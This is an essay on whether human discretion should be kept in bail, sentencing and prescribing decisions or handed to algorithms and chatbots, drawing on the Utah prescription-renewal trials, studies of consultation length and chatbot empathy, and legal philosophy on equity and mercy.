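# Human discretion and algorithmic decisions in medicine and the courts

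## What discretion is, and what it means to optimise a decision

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. Judges use it when they set bail or pass sentence, and doctors use it when they choose a treatment, order a test or decide to wait. They often use it slowly and unevenly. Two judges may treat similar defendants differently, and a consultation can take ten minutes to reach the main problem. Computer programs can now make or recommend many of the same choices in seconds. Some lawyers, doctors and philosophers think some of the slowness and variation is worth keeping. Others argue that discretion mostly produces inconsistency, bias and errors that a formula would avoid.

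### A bail hearing and a prescription renewal

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, people arrested for the more serious misdemeanours may go before a magistrate for a bail hearing. After hearing from the prosecutor and the public defender, the magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave on a promise to return to court, and a secured bond, which lets the defendant leave only once someone has put up a sum of money set by the magistrate. Either may carry supervision conditions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 of these decisions and found that the magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5%. The choice has limits, in that a magistrate who sets a sum the defendant cannot afford certifies on the hearing form that no milder condition could "reasonably assure" the safety of the community or protect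 against flight.

In the second, more ordinary case, a patient with high blood pressure runs low on tablets and asks for more. A clinician can renew the prescription unchanged, change the dose, switch the drug, order a blood test first or ask the patient to come in. The Utah Medical Board (2026) treats every refill as an occasion for the clinician to look for side effects and new drug interactions and to check that the medicine still works.

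Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to make the same request to a chatbot made by Doctronic. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the trial, and its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days but no new prescriptions or changes to treatment. The chatbot therefore has far fewer options than the clinician. It can renew the prescription, refuse or transfer the patient, but it cannot lower a dose.

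### Weak and strong discretion, rules and standards

In the 1960s the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a weak sense of "discretion" from a strong one. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in the weak sense, because the order sets a standard that nobody can apply mechanically. The sergeant has to judge who the most experienced soldiers are, and may get it wrong. (Dworkin also called discretion weak where an official has the last word, as a referee does.) If the order is to take any five soldiers, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order contains no standard that settles the choice. The sergeant could still choose stupidly or spitefully, but no choice of five would disobey the order.

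Dworkin denied that judges have strong discretion when the legal rules run out, and attacked other jurists for saying that they do. *Dworkin as Quixote*, a critical reply, argues that most of those jurists had meant only weak discretion. This distinction determines what a machine could improve. When discretion is weak, there is an answer that the official may miss and a machine might find more often, but several answers are acceptable under strong discretion, so a machine cannot be more accurate. The Harris County magistrate seems to have some of each kind. Whether a defendant is likely to flee has an answer, but the phrase "reasonably assure" does not specify how much risk the public should bear.

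Lawmakers widen or narrow discretion by choosing between standards and rules. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act ("no driving above 50 km/h"), while a standard's is set afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what someone did ("no driving at an unreasonable speed"). Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and are harder for people to interpret in advance. Rules also cover some cases they should not and miss others they should cover.

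Harris County has moved from rules towards discretion in bail decisions. Until a court-approved settlement in 2019, a rigid bail schedule tied release to the ability to pay. Magistrates then had more discretion, particularly in the more serious misdemeanour cases. Utah has been moving towards rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's chatbot ask anyone renewing certain blood thinners a fixed list of questions, including ones about unusual bruising, recent procedures and newly started painkillers. Any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. The rule would renew the prescription of a patient who had not noticed their bleeding, while also sending someone who had bruised a shin on a coffee table to a doctor unnecessarily.

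Kaplow distinguishes when a command's content is fixed from how complex it is, which helps classify algorithms. A scoring formula with a hundred inputs is still a rule, because someone fixed its content before the case arose. Doctronic's chatbot is harder to classify because it runs on generative AI, and nobody has written out in advance how it will treat every answer.

### Prediction and decision

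A magistrate who wonders whether a defendant will come back to court is making a prediction. Setting bail is a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, offer a small model that keeps the two apart. Call the outcome Y: a new arrest, say, or a missed court date. A risk assessment tool, meaning a formula that scores the chance of such an outcome, works from recorded facts X, such as age, charge and criminal history. Its prediction is

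Ŷₘ = f(X).

A judge has X too, but also facts about the case that nobody entered in the data, U, and irrelevant or barely informative cues, ε, such as the judge's own fatigue. The judge's prediction is

Ŷₕ = g(X, U, ε).

The letters f and g stand for how the tool and the judge each turn information into a forecast. The judge's private information, U, can make the judge's forecast better than the tool's, and ε makes it worse. A judge may also weigh the recorded facts less consistently than the tool does. The model does not determine which effect is larger, and this may differ between courts and between judges.

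The Harris County hearing forms give examples of U. One defendant had missed a court date, which counts against release, but told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. Two other men had the same charge in the data, a Class A misdemeanour of family assault, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted the first man a personal bond and refused one to the second. Manchanda and colleagues found that about 18% of decisions fitted none of the simple formulas that otherwise described the magistrate's record. They read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced every one to a form error, to charges in other counties or to details like those above. They call all of this noise, because it disturbs their models. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms much of it is U,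 and some of it is the best reason for holding a hearing. They also point out that courts could record the severity of an assault consistently, which would move it from U to X.

In the renewal case, X is the pharmacy's record of what the patient has collected plus whatever the patient tells the chatbot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a full medical record might add kidney function, blood pressure over time, a note that a hospital stopped the drug last month, or a doctor's suspicion that the patient is not taking it. These facts are on record, but they belong to U for any system that cannot retrieve them. Other facts surface only in conversation. In *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, from Straight Arrow News, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking for a renewal.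 A patient could also type that into a chatbot, so Aaron worries less about the missing fact than about who judges whether the drug caused the symptom.

Doctors who have access to U may also not use it. The Utah office notes that covering clinicians in ordinary practices often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, though it concedes that national data on this are thin. A tired doctor at the end of such a queue may use hardly any U and add a lot of ε.

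Even with a perfect forecast, someone must still decide how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 35% chance of reoffending. Let *a* be the harm of releasing someone who then offends, and *b* the harm of detaining someone who would not have. If *p* is the chance of an offence, the expected harm is *p* × *a* for release and (1 − *p*) × *b* for detention, so detention is the lesser harm when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). Two people who accept the 35% forecast can therefore decide differently. One who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 20% and will detain, while one who thinks the two errors are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and will release the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter, and add that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, which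 a forecast of reoffending does not include. Similarly, a doctor who knows the exact odds of a side effect still needs to ask how much the patient would mind it.

### What an optimiser maximises

Algorithmic optimisation means choosing decisions by a computed rule that scores best on a stated measure, such as accuracy, speed or cost. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks any such problem into a set of possible decisions, an objective to maximise and constraints that the answer must respect. Each part involves a value judgement. Whoever lists the possible decisions also determines which options are left out, such as the dose change missing from the chatbot's menu. Whoever writes the objective has to weigh different goals against each other, and may omit some. Fairness is often treated as a constraint, so someone has to choose a measurable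 version of it.

An optimiser can do exactly what its designers specified and still give an absurd answer. The BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht* describes an old problem, finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. The solution was flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, because the problem didn't account for people wanting to enjoy their food. A prediction tool can similarly be accurate but useless to a judge. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts "no offence" for everyone is right more than 95% of the time.

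JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the required measures for the Doctronic trial include patient satisfaction and time to renewal. Time to renewal is worth tracking because people who run out of medicine can come to harm. But if it were the only measure, asking a patient about their headaches would count only as a delay.

### From decision support to automated decision

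Software can have more or less control over the final decision. Decision support, such as the risk assessment tools in American courts, gives a score or recommendation to a person who then decides. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case.

The Utah trials are designed to move from physician review before a prescription goes out to review afterwards. Healthesystems, summarising Doctronic's contract, describes a first phase in which a physician reviews renewals for 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and a second in which physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The Associated Press reported that in July 2026 doctors were still checking every order and Doctronic expected to automate fully soon. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions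 Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) sets out the plan for a newer trial, which goes beyond renewals. An app from the company Nolla Health examines a scan of the patient's face, picks one of eight creams or gels, and writes the prescription under a clinician's name. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they have gone out. Later, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

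If a prescription goes out before a doctor has looked at it, the decision is automated, regardless of whose name is on the prescription. Later review may catch a mistake in time and may improve the system for future patients, but it does not add a person's judgement to the original decision. A doctor who clicks through a refill queue, or a magistrate who sets bail by reading the amount off a schedule, also comes close to automation, even though no AI is involved.

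### Three reasons to keep an inefficiency, and a perfect machine

Suppose renewing a prescription takes fifteen minutes with a doctor and two with a chatbot. The extra thirteen minutes may have instrumental value, meaning they are valuable for their results. For example, the conversation might reveal a rash or persuade the patient to keep taking the tablets. The time then looks wasted only because the measure used omits those results, which a better measure could in principle include.

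Constitutive value is the value something has because it is part of what makes an act the act it is. Someone who copies an engine's moves in a chess game may reach a fine position, but has not played well, and arguably has not played at all. Manchanda and colleagues describe an impartial judge as an essential element of due process. This can be read constitutively, to mean that a defendant who gets the right bail with nobody listening has not had a hearing. That reading leaves open why hearings matter, since a person could accept it and still care about fair procedure only because it keeps the peace.

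Something has final value if it is good regardless of its consequences. One might think a doctor's attention to a frightened patient has final value, even when it changes neither the treatment nor how the patient feels a week later.

A thought experiment helps to tell these apart. Suppose a machine always reaches, in a second, the outcome that the best human would have reached on bail or a renewal. The argument that humans should decide because they decide better then fails, and so does the appeal to U, since the machine's answers match those of someone who had it. Human involvement still has some instrumental value, because the machine copies the decision but not the meeting. Defendants who have spoken to a magistrate might be more likely to return to court, and doctors who stop handling renewals might lose the skill. Now suppose the machine reproduces those benefits too. People who then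 have no objection were concerned with results, and for them the dispute is about how good real machines are. Those who still object are claiming constitutive or final value, and they must explain what is missing beyond the fact that no human made the decision.

The experiment assumes that "the outcome the best human would have reached" is a single outcome. Where discretion is strong, equally good judges will reach different outcomes, and the machine's designers have to choose among them. It would also be hard to tell whether a real system had come close to matching the best human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report how often its system and the reviewing physicians agree. A rate of 100% would mean that the system gives the same answers as the physicians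 who happened to review it, including any mistakes they made.

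## What a slow consultation does for a patient

The case for keeping slow consultations has three premises:

1. An unhurried conversation brings out facts and preferences that no record holds.
2. Many treatment choices depend on what the patient values.
3. Attention from a responsible person is itself part of care.

If these claims are true, a clinic that optimises for the number of patients seen or the share of correct diagnoses loses something that neither measure captures. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a correct diagnosis helps only if doctors and patients then act on it well, so better diagnosis does not by itself imply better health.

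Only the premise about attention requires a person. The premises about facts and values concern results, so a machine that asked the right questions and used the answers would satisfy both.

### Facts that come out when someone asks

The bioethicists Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital patient who cannot walk on level ground. An algorithm working from the medical record might send the patient home for physiotherapy, although one question would have revealed that the home has stairs at the front entrance and up to the bedroom.

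In *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (2020), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues measured how often doctors ask such questions. Patients at six American veterans' medical centres carried audio recorders into 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians. Coders listened for clues that something in a patient's life was getting in the way of treatment, such as missed appointments or a rise in blood sugar. They found 6,860 clues, and the clinicians asked about 55% of them. Asking turned up a relevant circumstance 57% of the time. One patient with worsening diabetes said that someone had twice stolen their medicines from the entryway of their building. The clinician had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later the patient's blood sugar was almost back to its earlier level. Another patient mentioned giving up basketball because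 of a bad knee. The clinician treated the knee but did not discuss other ways to exercise, and the patient's blood sugar kept rising.

Four to six months after each visit, coders checked whether the original problem had improved, without knowing what kind of plan the clinician had made. The problem had improved in 73% of cases where the plan dealt with the patient's circumstances and in 46% of cases where it did not. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of plan, and clinicians may have dealt with the circumstances that were easiest to fix, such as where a parcel was delivered, rather than harder ones such as poverty.

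So the facts seem to matter, but doctors missed almost half of the clues. These omissions are hard to see afterwards, because a doctor who raises the dose of a drug the patient cannot afford will still write a sensible note. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* describes earlier research in which actors posed as patients in 400 visits. Doctors who overlooked such clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

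Patients can answer some of a doctor's questions on a form. In a randomised trial at two Chicago health centres, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, gave patients a questionnaire before 452 visits. For the intervention group, software showed the doctor the answers, along with warning signs from the record such as repeated emergency visits. Doctors in this group took account of 58% of the relevant circumstances, against 50% in the control group, but their patients' problems were no more likely to improve. Human assistants also helped, working through the questionnaire with 95% of the patients.

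The premise about hidden facts therefore supports asking more and better questions. It does not yet show that a doctor has to ask them.

### Two patients with the same record

Suppose two 60-year-old women, Ruth and Helen, have type 2 diabetes. Their records show the same weight, kidney function and insulin dose. Both women's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, has risen from 7.2% to 9.1%. From the records alone, both seem to need more insulin.

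Ruth tells the doctor that she injects the full dose every evening. Helen says that her eyesight has got worse, and the doctor learns that she can no longer read the markings on the syringe and has been injecting too little. Ruth needs a higher dose, while Helen needs prefilled syringes, which the Chicago researchers suggest for such a patient. Prescribing Helen a higher dose wouldn't help her read the markings, and the new dose could be dangerous if a relative began measuring it correctly.

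Now suppose that both women take their insulin properly and their blood sugar settles at the same slightly high level. The doctor could intensify the treatment. To use invented figures, this would lower the ten-year chance of serious eye or kidney damage from 20% to 15%, but raise the chance of a severe episode of low blood sugar from 5% to 15%. Let *c* be how bad the patient thinks the damage would be, and *h* how bad she thinks the episode would be. Intensifying is the better choice for her when

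0.05 × *c* > 0.10 × *h*,

or in other words when she thinks the damage is more than twice as bad as the episode. Ruth watched her mother go blind from diabetes. She thinks the damage would be five times as bad, so she accepts the stronger treatment. Helen lives alone and drives a delivery van. She thinks the two would be equally bad, and declines.

Helen's eyesight was a missing fact, and it belongs in the record once somebody has found it. The women's second disagreement would remain even if the doctor knew everything about their bodies, and it isn't really the doctor's to settle. Janhonen and colleagues hold that medical decisions belong to patients, which would make it the doctor's task to find out what *c* and *h* are. A questionnaire does this better than a doctor who guesses.

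### How often doctors ask what patients want

In shared decision-making, the doctor sets out the options and the patient's preferences help to settle the choice. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, a 2025 review of 29 studies, examined how much this happens in general practice. All the studies used OPTION, in which observers score how far a doctor involves the patient, up to 100%. The average score was 21.7% in studies published before 2012 and 18.7% in those published from 2013 onwards, so practice seems to have changed little despite two decades of enthusiasm for the idea.

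Scores improved when doctors had training, or when patients had lists of questions to ask or decision aids, which lay out the options and their likely results. Longer consultations did not score higher. Six studies timed consultations before and after adding training, question lists or decision aids, and the average length rose from 15.6 to 17.5 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

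This weakens the case for defending the slow consultation on the grounds that it respects what patients value. Patients' values do seem to matter to the choice of treatment, as the diabetes example shows, but most doctors do not seem to act on them, and some of what helps is printed material. A defender could reply that people often arrive without settled preferences and work them out by talking. Helen may not know how much she fears an episode while driving until someone asks what a normal working day is like. This is a good reason to use a conversation rather than a tick-box form, but it does not settle who or what should have that conversation with the patient.

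### Whether extra minutes help

Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, used time stamps from 8.1 million American primary care visits. The median doctor averaged 18.9 minutes per patient. They compared each doctor's longer visits with the same doctor's shorter ones, so the results cannot be explained by careful doctors being slower. Among patients with colds and similar infections, 55.7% of visits ended in an antibiotic prescription that the patient should not have had. That rate fell by 0.11 percentage points with each extra minute. If the relationship held over longer periods, ten more minutes would lower the rate to about 54.6%. Extra time made almost no difference to prescriptions of risky combinations of opioids and sedatives, and prescriptions of drugs that older people should avoid rose very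 slightly.

Other findings are no more encouraging. *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found that, in five Minnesota practices, patients with new pain who had not taken opioids before were more likely to get them in appointments of half an hour or more than in 15-minute ones. *A new marker of primary care utilization* summarises older research in which doctors with longer average visits gave more vaccinations and more health advice. In trials that changed how long the same doctors spent with patients, these gains did not appear. The trials had too many limitations to show whether longer visits cause the benefit, but doctors who take their time may well differ from their colleagues in other ways too.

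A long visit can also contain little conversation. *The extent of interruptions to primary care medical officers' consultations* found that most consultations in clinics in South Africa's Western Cape were interrupted four times, most commonly so that the doctor could look up or write down the patient's information. Doctors spent a median of ten minutes per consultation on work for the patient that did not involve talking to them. In *An Observational Study of Physicians' Workflow Interruptions in Outpatient Departments in China*, which covered 904 visits, interruptions came about six times an hour overall but about 20 times an hour while doctors were asking about the patient's history, which is when interruptions most hinder a doctor who hopes to hear something unexpected.

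Counts of interruptions cannot show what patients left unsaid, but *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?* reports comments on this from doctors who had trained in letting patients speak first. One said that a very important part of a patient's problem came out "only after the third 'uh-huh'". Some others found that the technique made it harder to finish on time. Using the existing minutes better looks more promising than simply adding more, though a doctor with five minutes probably has little time to let a patient keep talking.

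### Seeing the same doctor for years

Doctors can also learn about a patient over many short visits. Researchers call this continuity of care, and often measure it as the share of a patient's consultations with their usual doctor. In *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, Engström, André and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies from at least nine health systems, with about 15 million patients. They concluded that higher continuity probably lowers early deaths by 10–15% and hospital admissions by a similar amount. In one Norwegian study, patients who had kept the same general practitioner for over 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than those in their first year with a general practitioner. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, also from Norway, found that people with chronic lung disease who rarely saw their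 own doctor about it had a 47% higher risk of dying within two years than those who nearly always did.

All 18 studies in the review were observational. Illness can disrupt continuity, and practices that keep their doctors may be better run in other ways. Most of the studies found the same association after adjusting for patients' health, so the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate rather than weak. But the result depends on how researchers measure continuity. *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed American Medicare patients for five years. Patients who reported a long relationship with their doctor were less likely to die, while those whose insurance claims showed a high share of visits to one doctor were more likely to die.

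Doctors' departures offer a better test, since patients do not choose when their doctor leaves. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) follows 21,737 Swedish patients after 323 such departures. Before the departure, about three-quarters of these patients' visits had been with the doctor who left. The researchers compared them with patients at unaffected practices and with patients at the same practice whose own doctor had stayed. Losing the doctor had a negligible effect on how much care patients used, and the changes that did occur came mostly from the practice being short of staff.

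The Swedish study measured use of care rather than deaths, and Swedish practices are large, with shared records and highly trained nurses. It suggests that a well-organised team can replace much of what one familiar doctor provides, at least over a few years. Ellegård and colleagues cite studies from other countries in which patients who lost their doctor were diagnosed with cancer or chronic disease sooner, sometimes because someone new had examined them. A doctor who has known a patient for years may stop looking for new problems, and Engström and colleagues add that a doctor who is fond of a patient may put off raising a difficult subject.

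The evidence on continuity supports keeping a human doctor more strongly than the evidence on visit length does, because continuity probably works partly through the personal relationship. Patients who trust their doctor are more likely to take their medicines, and doctors feel more responsible for people they know. A good shared record or a machine with a long memory could supply the knowledge without the relationship, but nobody has yet shown how much of the lower death rate associated with continuity would remain. Continuity is a weaker argument for long visits, because a doctor who has known Helen for ten years might notice her squinting as she comes through the door.

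### Blease's case for "Dr Bot"

The health informatics researcher and philosopher Charlotte Blease argues in *Dr Bot* (2025) that AI can and should replace doctors, at least in primary care. According to *Dr AI will see you now*, a hostile review by the anaesthesiologist Dworkin (not the legal philosopher), Blease holds that AI would diagnose more accurately, remove much of the noise and bias in doctors' decisions, and even show more empathy. As the review describes her view, patients find it easier to talk to a machine and tell it more, and doctors' shortcomings come from their being human.

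The evidence on real consultations makes this a serious argument. Most patients have no way of choosing the good, slow consultation that its defenders tend to describe. *Investigating the relationship between consultation length and quality of tele-dermatology E-consults* cites a review of 67 countries in which average length ran from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care*, a study of 510 South Korean consultations, the average was just over five minutes. Neprash and colleagues found that the same American doctor gave Black patients about half a minute less than white patients, and gave publicly insured patients less time than privately insured ones, even though the privately insured were healthier on average.

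Longer consultations can also harm the patients still waiting to be seen. A doctor with four hours of clinic time can see 24 patients for ten minutes each or 16 for fifteen. The longer visits leave eight people for another day, and some will get worse while they wait. This harm is easy to overlook because it happens at home. Neprash and colleagues cite an estimate that a primary care clinician would need 27 hours a day to give a typical list of patients all the care guidelines recommend, so more goodwill from doctors will not solve the problem.

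The philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote at length, argues that those who want to keep human decision-makers bear the burden of proof. He says that preferring a less accurate decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, puts patients at risk, and he calls this preference a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for it.

Dworkin replies with stories from the operating theatre. In one, a patient with a history of drug abuse denied having taken cocaine, which can be dangerous under anaesthetic. Dworkin suspected a lie and warned that lying would be fatal, and the patient admitted taking it. Dworkin argues from such cases that judgement means going from general concepts back to the individual, which takes experience and intuition. AI cannot do this, Dworkin says, because it works only with words. Blease would call the story "anecdata",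 and one success does not show how often doctors' suspicions are wrong. Dworkin also accepts that swapping anecdotes will not settle the matter.

Two recent studies come closer to testing it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. In two further chats, the patient turned out to want to discuss something other than the reason recorded for the visit. A slow consultation should bring out this kind of fact, and here a text chat with an AI system did. The 20 patients interviewed often described AMIE as empathetic, and some said they felt less pressure than with clinicians.

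Other doctors compared the treatment plans without knowing whether a doctor or AMIE had written them. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but judged the human doctors' plans more practical and cheaper. The comparison favoured the human doctors, who had seen the patient and could read the AMIE chat, but one would also expect knowledge of a patient's life to make a plan more practical. The study had no control group and left out mental health complaints.

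*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was the larger study, a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Some patients answered a chatbot's questions for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, who received a summary. Their time with the specialist fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, but they rated the specialist as more attentive than the control group did (3.87 against 3.36 out of 5). Doctors in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it.

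In this trial, doctors saw patients faster and patients felt they received more attention, contrary to what the argument for slowness would suggest. But if the chatbot's questions count, patients who used it spent about 6.6 minutes in total talking about their illness, longer than the control group. They also knew they had used the chatbot, and doctors in the control group had been told only the patient's age and sex. The trial is therefore good evidence that someone or something should ask questions before a very short visit. It is weaker evidence about replacing the specialist, because every patient still saw one.

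### Rated empathy and being cared for

A lot of data supports Blease's claim about empathy. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies that compared the two, and the chatbot scored higher for empathy in 13 of them. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, roughly two points on a ten-point scale. These were fairly early chatbots, mostly ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

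Nearly all of this evidence concerns short written replies, which leave out a doctor's voice, face and silences. The raters were usually clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures. Some of the human replies came from doctors answering strangers for free on Reddit. Howcroft and colleagues note that empathic care can reduce patients' pain and distress, but a high score for a written reply does not establish that the reply would do so.

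Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, looked at what the raters were responding to. Each of 1,454 Americans read one patient's question and one reply, and imagined being the patient. The researchers varied both who had really written the reply and who the reader thought had written it. Average empathy ratings, out of 5, were as follows:

| Real author | Reader told "doctor" | Reader told "chatbot" |
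|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's replies did better than the doctors' under either label. Separate coders, who did not know that AI was involved, found them more reassuring and better tailored to the patient, and found the doctors' replies much more rushed. *Empathy AI in healthcare* likewise found that longer replies got higher ratings for compassion. Part of the chatbot's advantage may therefore be that it is under no time pressure. This suggests that patients value unhurried attention and that a machine can also seem to give it.

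Readers also rated any reply higher if they thought a doctor had written it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports the same pattern in nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants. Participants found identical AI replies more supportive when they believed the replies came from a human.

This could be simple prejudice in favour of doctors, but it also fits the premise that attention from a person is part of care. If only how patients felt mattered, a clinic could get the best result in the table by having a chatbot write the replies and signing them with a doctor's name. Most people would think the patients had been cheated, even if none of them ever found out. Part of that objection is to lying, which is wrong in other settings too. The rest seems to be that the patients wrongly believed somebody had thought about them.

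The same paper draws on the philosopher Kreitmair, who separates the expression of empathy from mutual recognition and from the responsibilities a clinician takes on. A chatbot can write that it understands how frightening a lump must be, but a doctor who says so can also be expected to follow up on the biopsy result and is accountable if they forget. Empathy ratings measure the expression of empathy but not whether anyone has taken on these responsibilities.

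This premise most directly supports keeping a human, but no trial can prove it because it is not a claim about results. Someone who only wants to get better, and does not mind whether anyone is thinking about them, is not making a factual mistake. The premise also supports less of the traditional consultation than its defenders may hope. It requires a person who knows about the patient, pays attention to them and takes responsibility, but that person need not spend ten minutes asking about symptoms. Doctors in the Boston study said that AMIE's summary let them spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it on advice and treatment. Patients will get that time only if the clinic leaves it in the appointment instead of using it to book someone else.

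## Why some hold that a person must decide a sentence

Unlike a patient offered treatment, a convicted defendant cannot refuse a prison sentence, which the state imposes deliberately as punishment. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore hold that a person must decide the sentence, even if a machine would choose much the same sentences, though their reasons differ. Some think that general rules give the wrong result in particular cases and that only a person can tell when. Others think that whoever punishes must answer for it, that a defendant has a right to be heard by someone who might be moved, or that judging someone guilty ought to weigh on whoever does it.

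Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, invented a case useful for comparing these arguments. John Smith, aged 25, has been out of work for a year and decides to rob a bank. He takes a gun, not meaning to use it, and waves it at a teller who seems too slow. He does not know that she is in very poor health, and she dies of a heart attack. Smith pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for a lighter punishment because he never intended her death. The law requires a sentence of between five and fifteen years. The sentencer must consider the nature of the crime, Smith's character and history, and whether he was under great stress, but the law does not specify how much each should count. Over much of that range the sentencer has strong discretion in Dworkin's sense, since nothing in the law makes eight years right and nine wrong.

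### Equity and mercy

Aristotle pointed out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be written in general terms, although the cases they govern vary endlessly. Eventually a law will give a result that its author would have rejected. Aristotle called the remedy equity, which means deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

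Few people would deny that general rules go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. But this is a reason to exclude machines only if only people can recognise such a case when it arises, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied Aristotle's idea to punishment in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She wanted judges to follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, asking how the person came to commit the offence. Such a judge will often find that hardship narrowed the offender's choices. The judge will then still hold the offender guilty, but punish less severely than the offence alone seems to require. In Smith's case, the judge would want to know what the year without work had been like.

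The United States Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) to strike down a state law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had stayed in the car as a lookout during a shop robbery in which the cashier was killed, and he said that another robber had forced him to come. Under the law, none of this could affect his sentence. In the leading opinion, three justices objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They held that the sentencer must consider each offender's character, record and crime before imposing death. They also noted that juries had often avoided automatic death sentences by refusing to convict people who were plainly guilty, so juries still exercised discretion, but through the verdict.

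*Woodson* gives only limited support to the case for human sentencers. The three justices required individual consideration only for the death penalty and called it good policy in other cases, so their opinion would not stop a legislature from fixing Smith's sentence at ten years. They also had no reason to ask whether the sentencer must be human, because nobody in the case had proposed anything else.

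Solove and Matsumi give a reason to doubt that a machine could decide a sentence. They argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that algorithms shift decisions towards whatever is easy to count, and that databases record what people did but not why. This is a fair criticism of a scoring formula, which might include Smith's age and employment record but not his desperation, though it is a weaker criticism of a language model, which can read his letter to the court.

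The main objection to mercy is that judges give it unevenly. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, found that judges' feelings about the people before them often affected their decisions, even in ways the law did not allow. If Smith gets six years because he reminds the judge of a nephew, a less appealing man with the same history may get ten. Defenders can reply that this is favouritism, and that equity means responding only to the particulars that matter. That definition is right, but a judge cannot simply shut out the particulars that don't matter. In the terms of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, equity needs private information, *U*, and the judge who finds it also brings irrelevant influences, *ε*.

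### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, tested how far judges and language models depart from the law. They gave the models two cases that federal judges had decided in other researchers' experiments.

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) reports the original war-crimes experiment. American federal judges spent 55 minutes on a lightly altered appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether the briefs made the defendant seem sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

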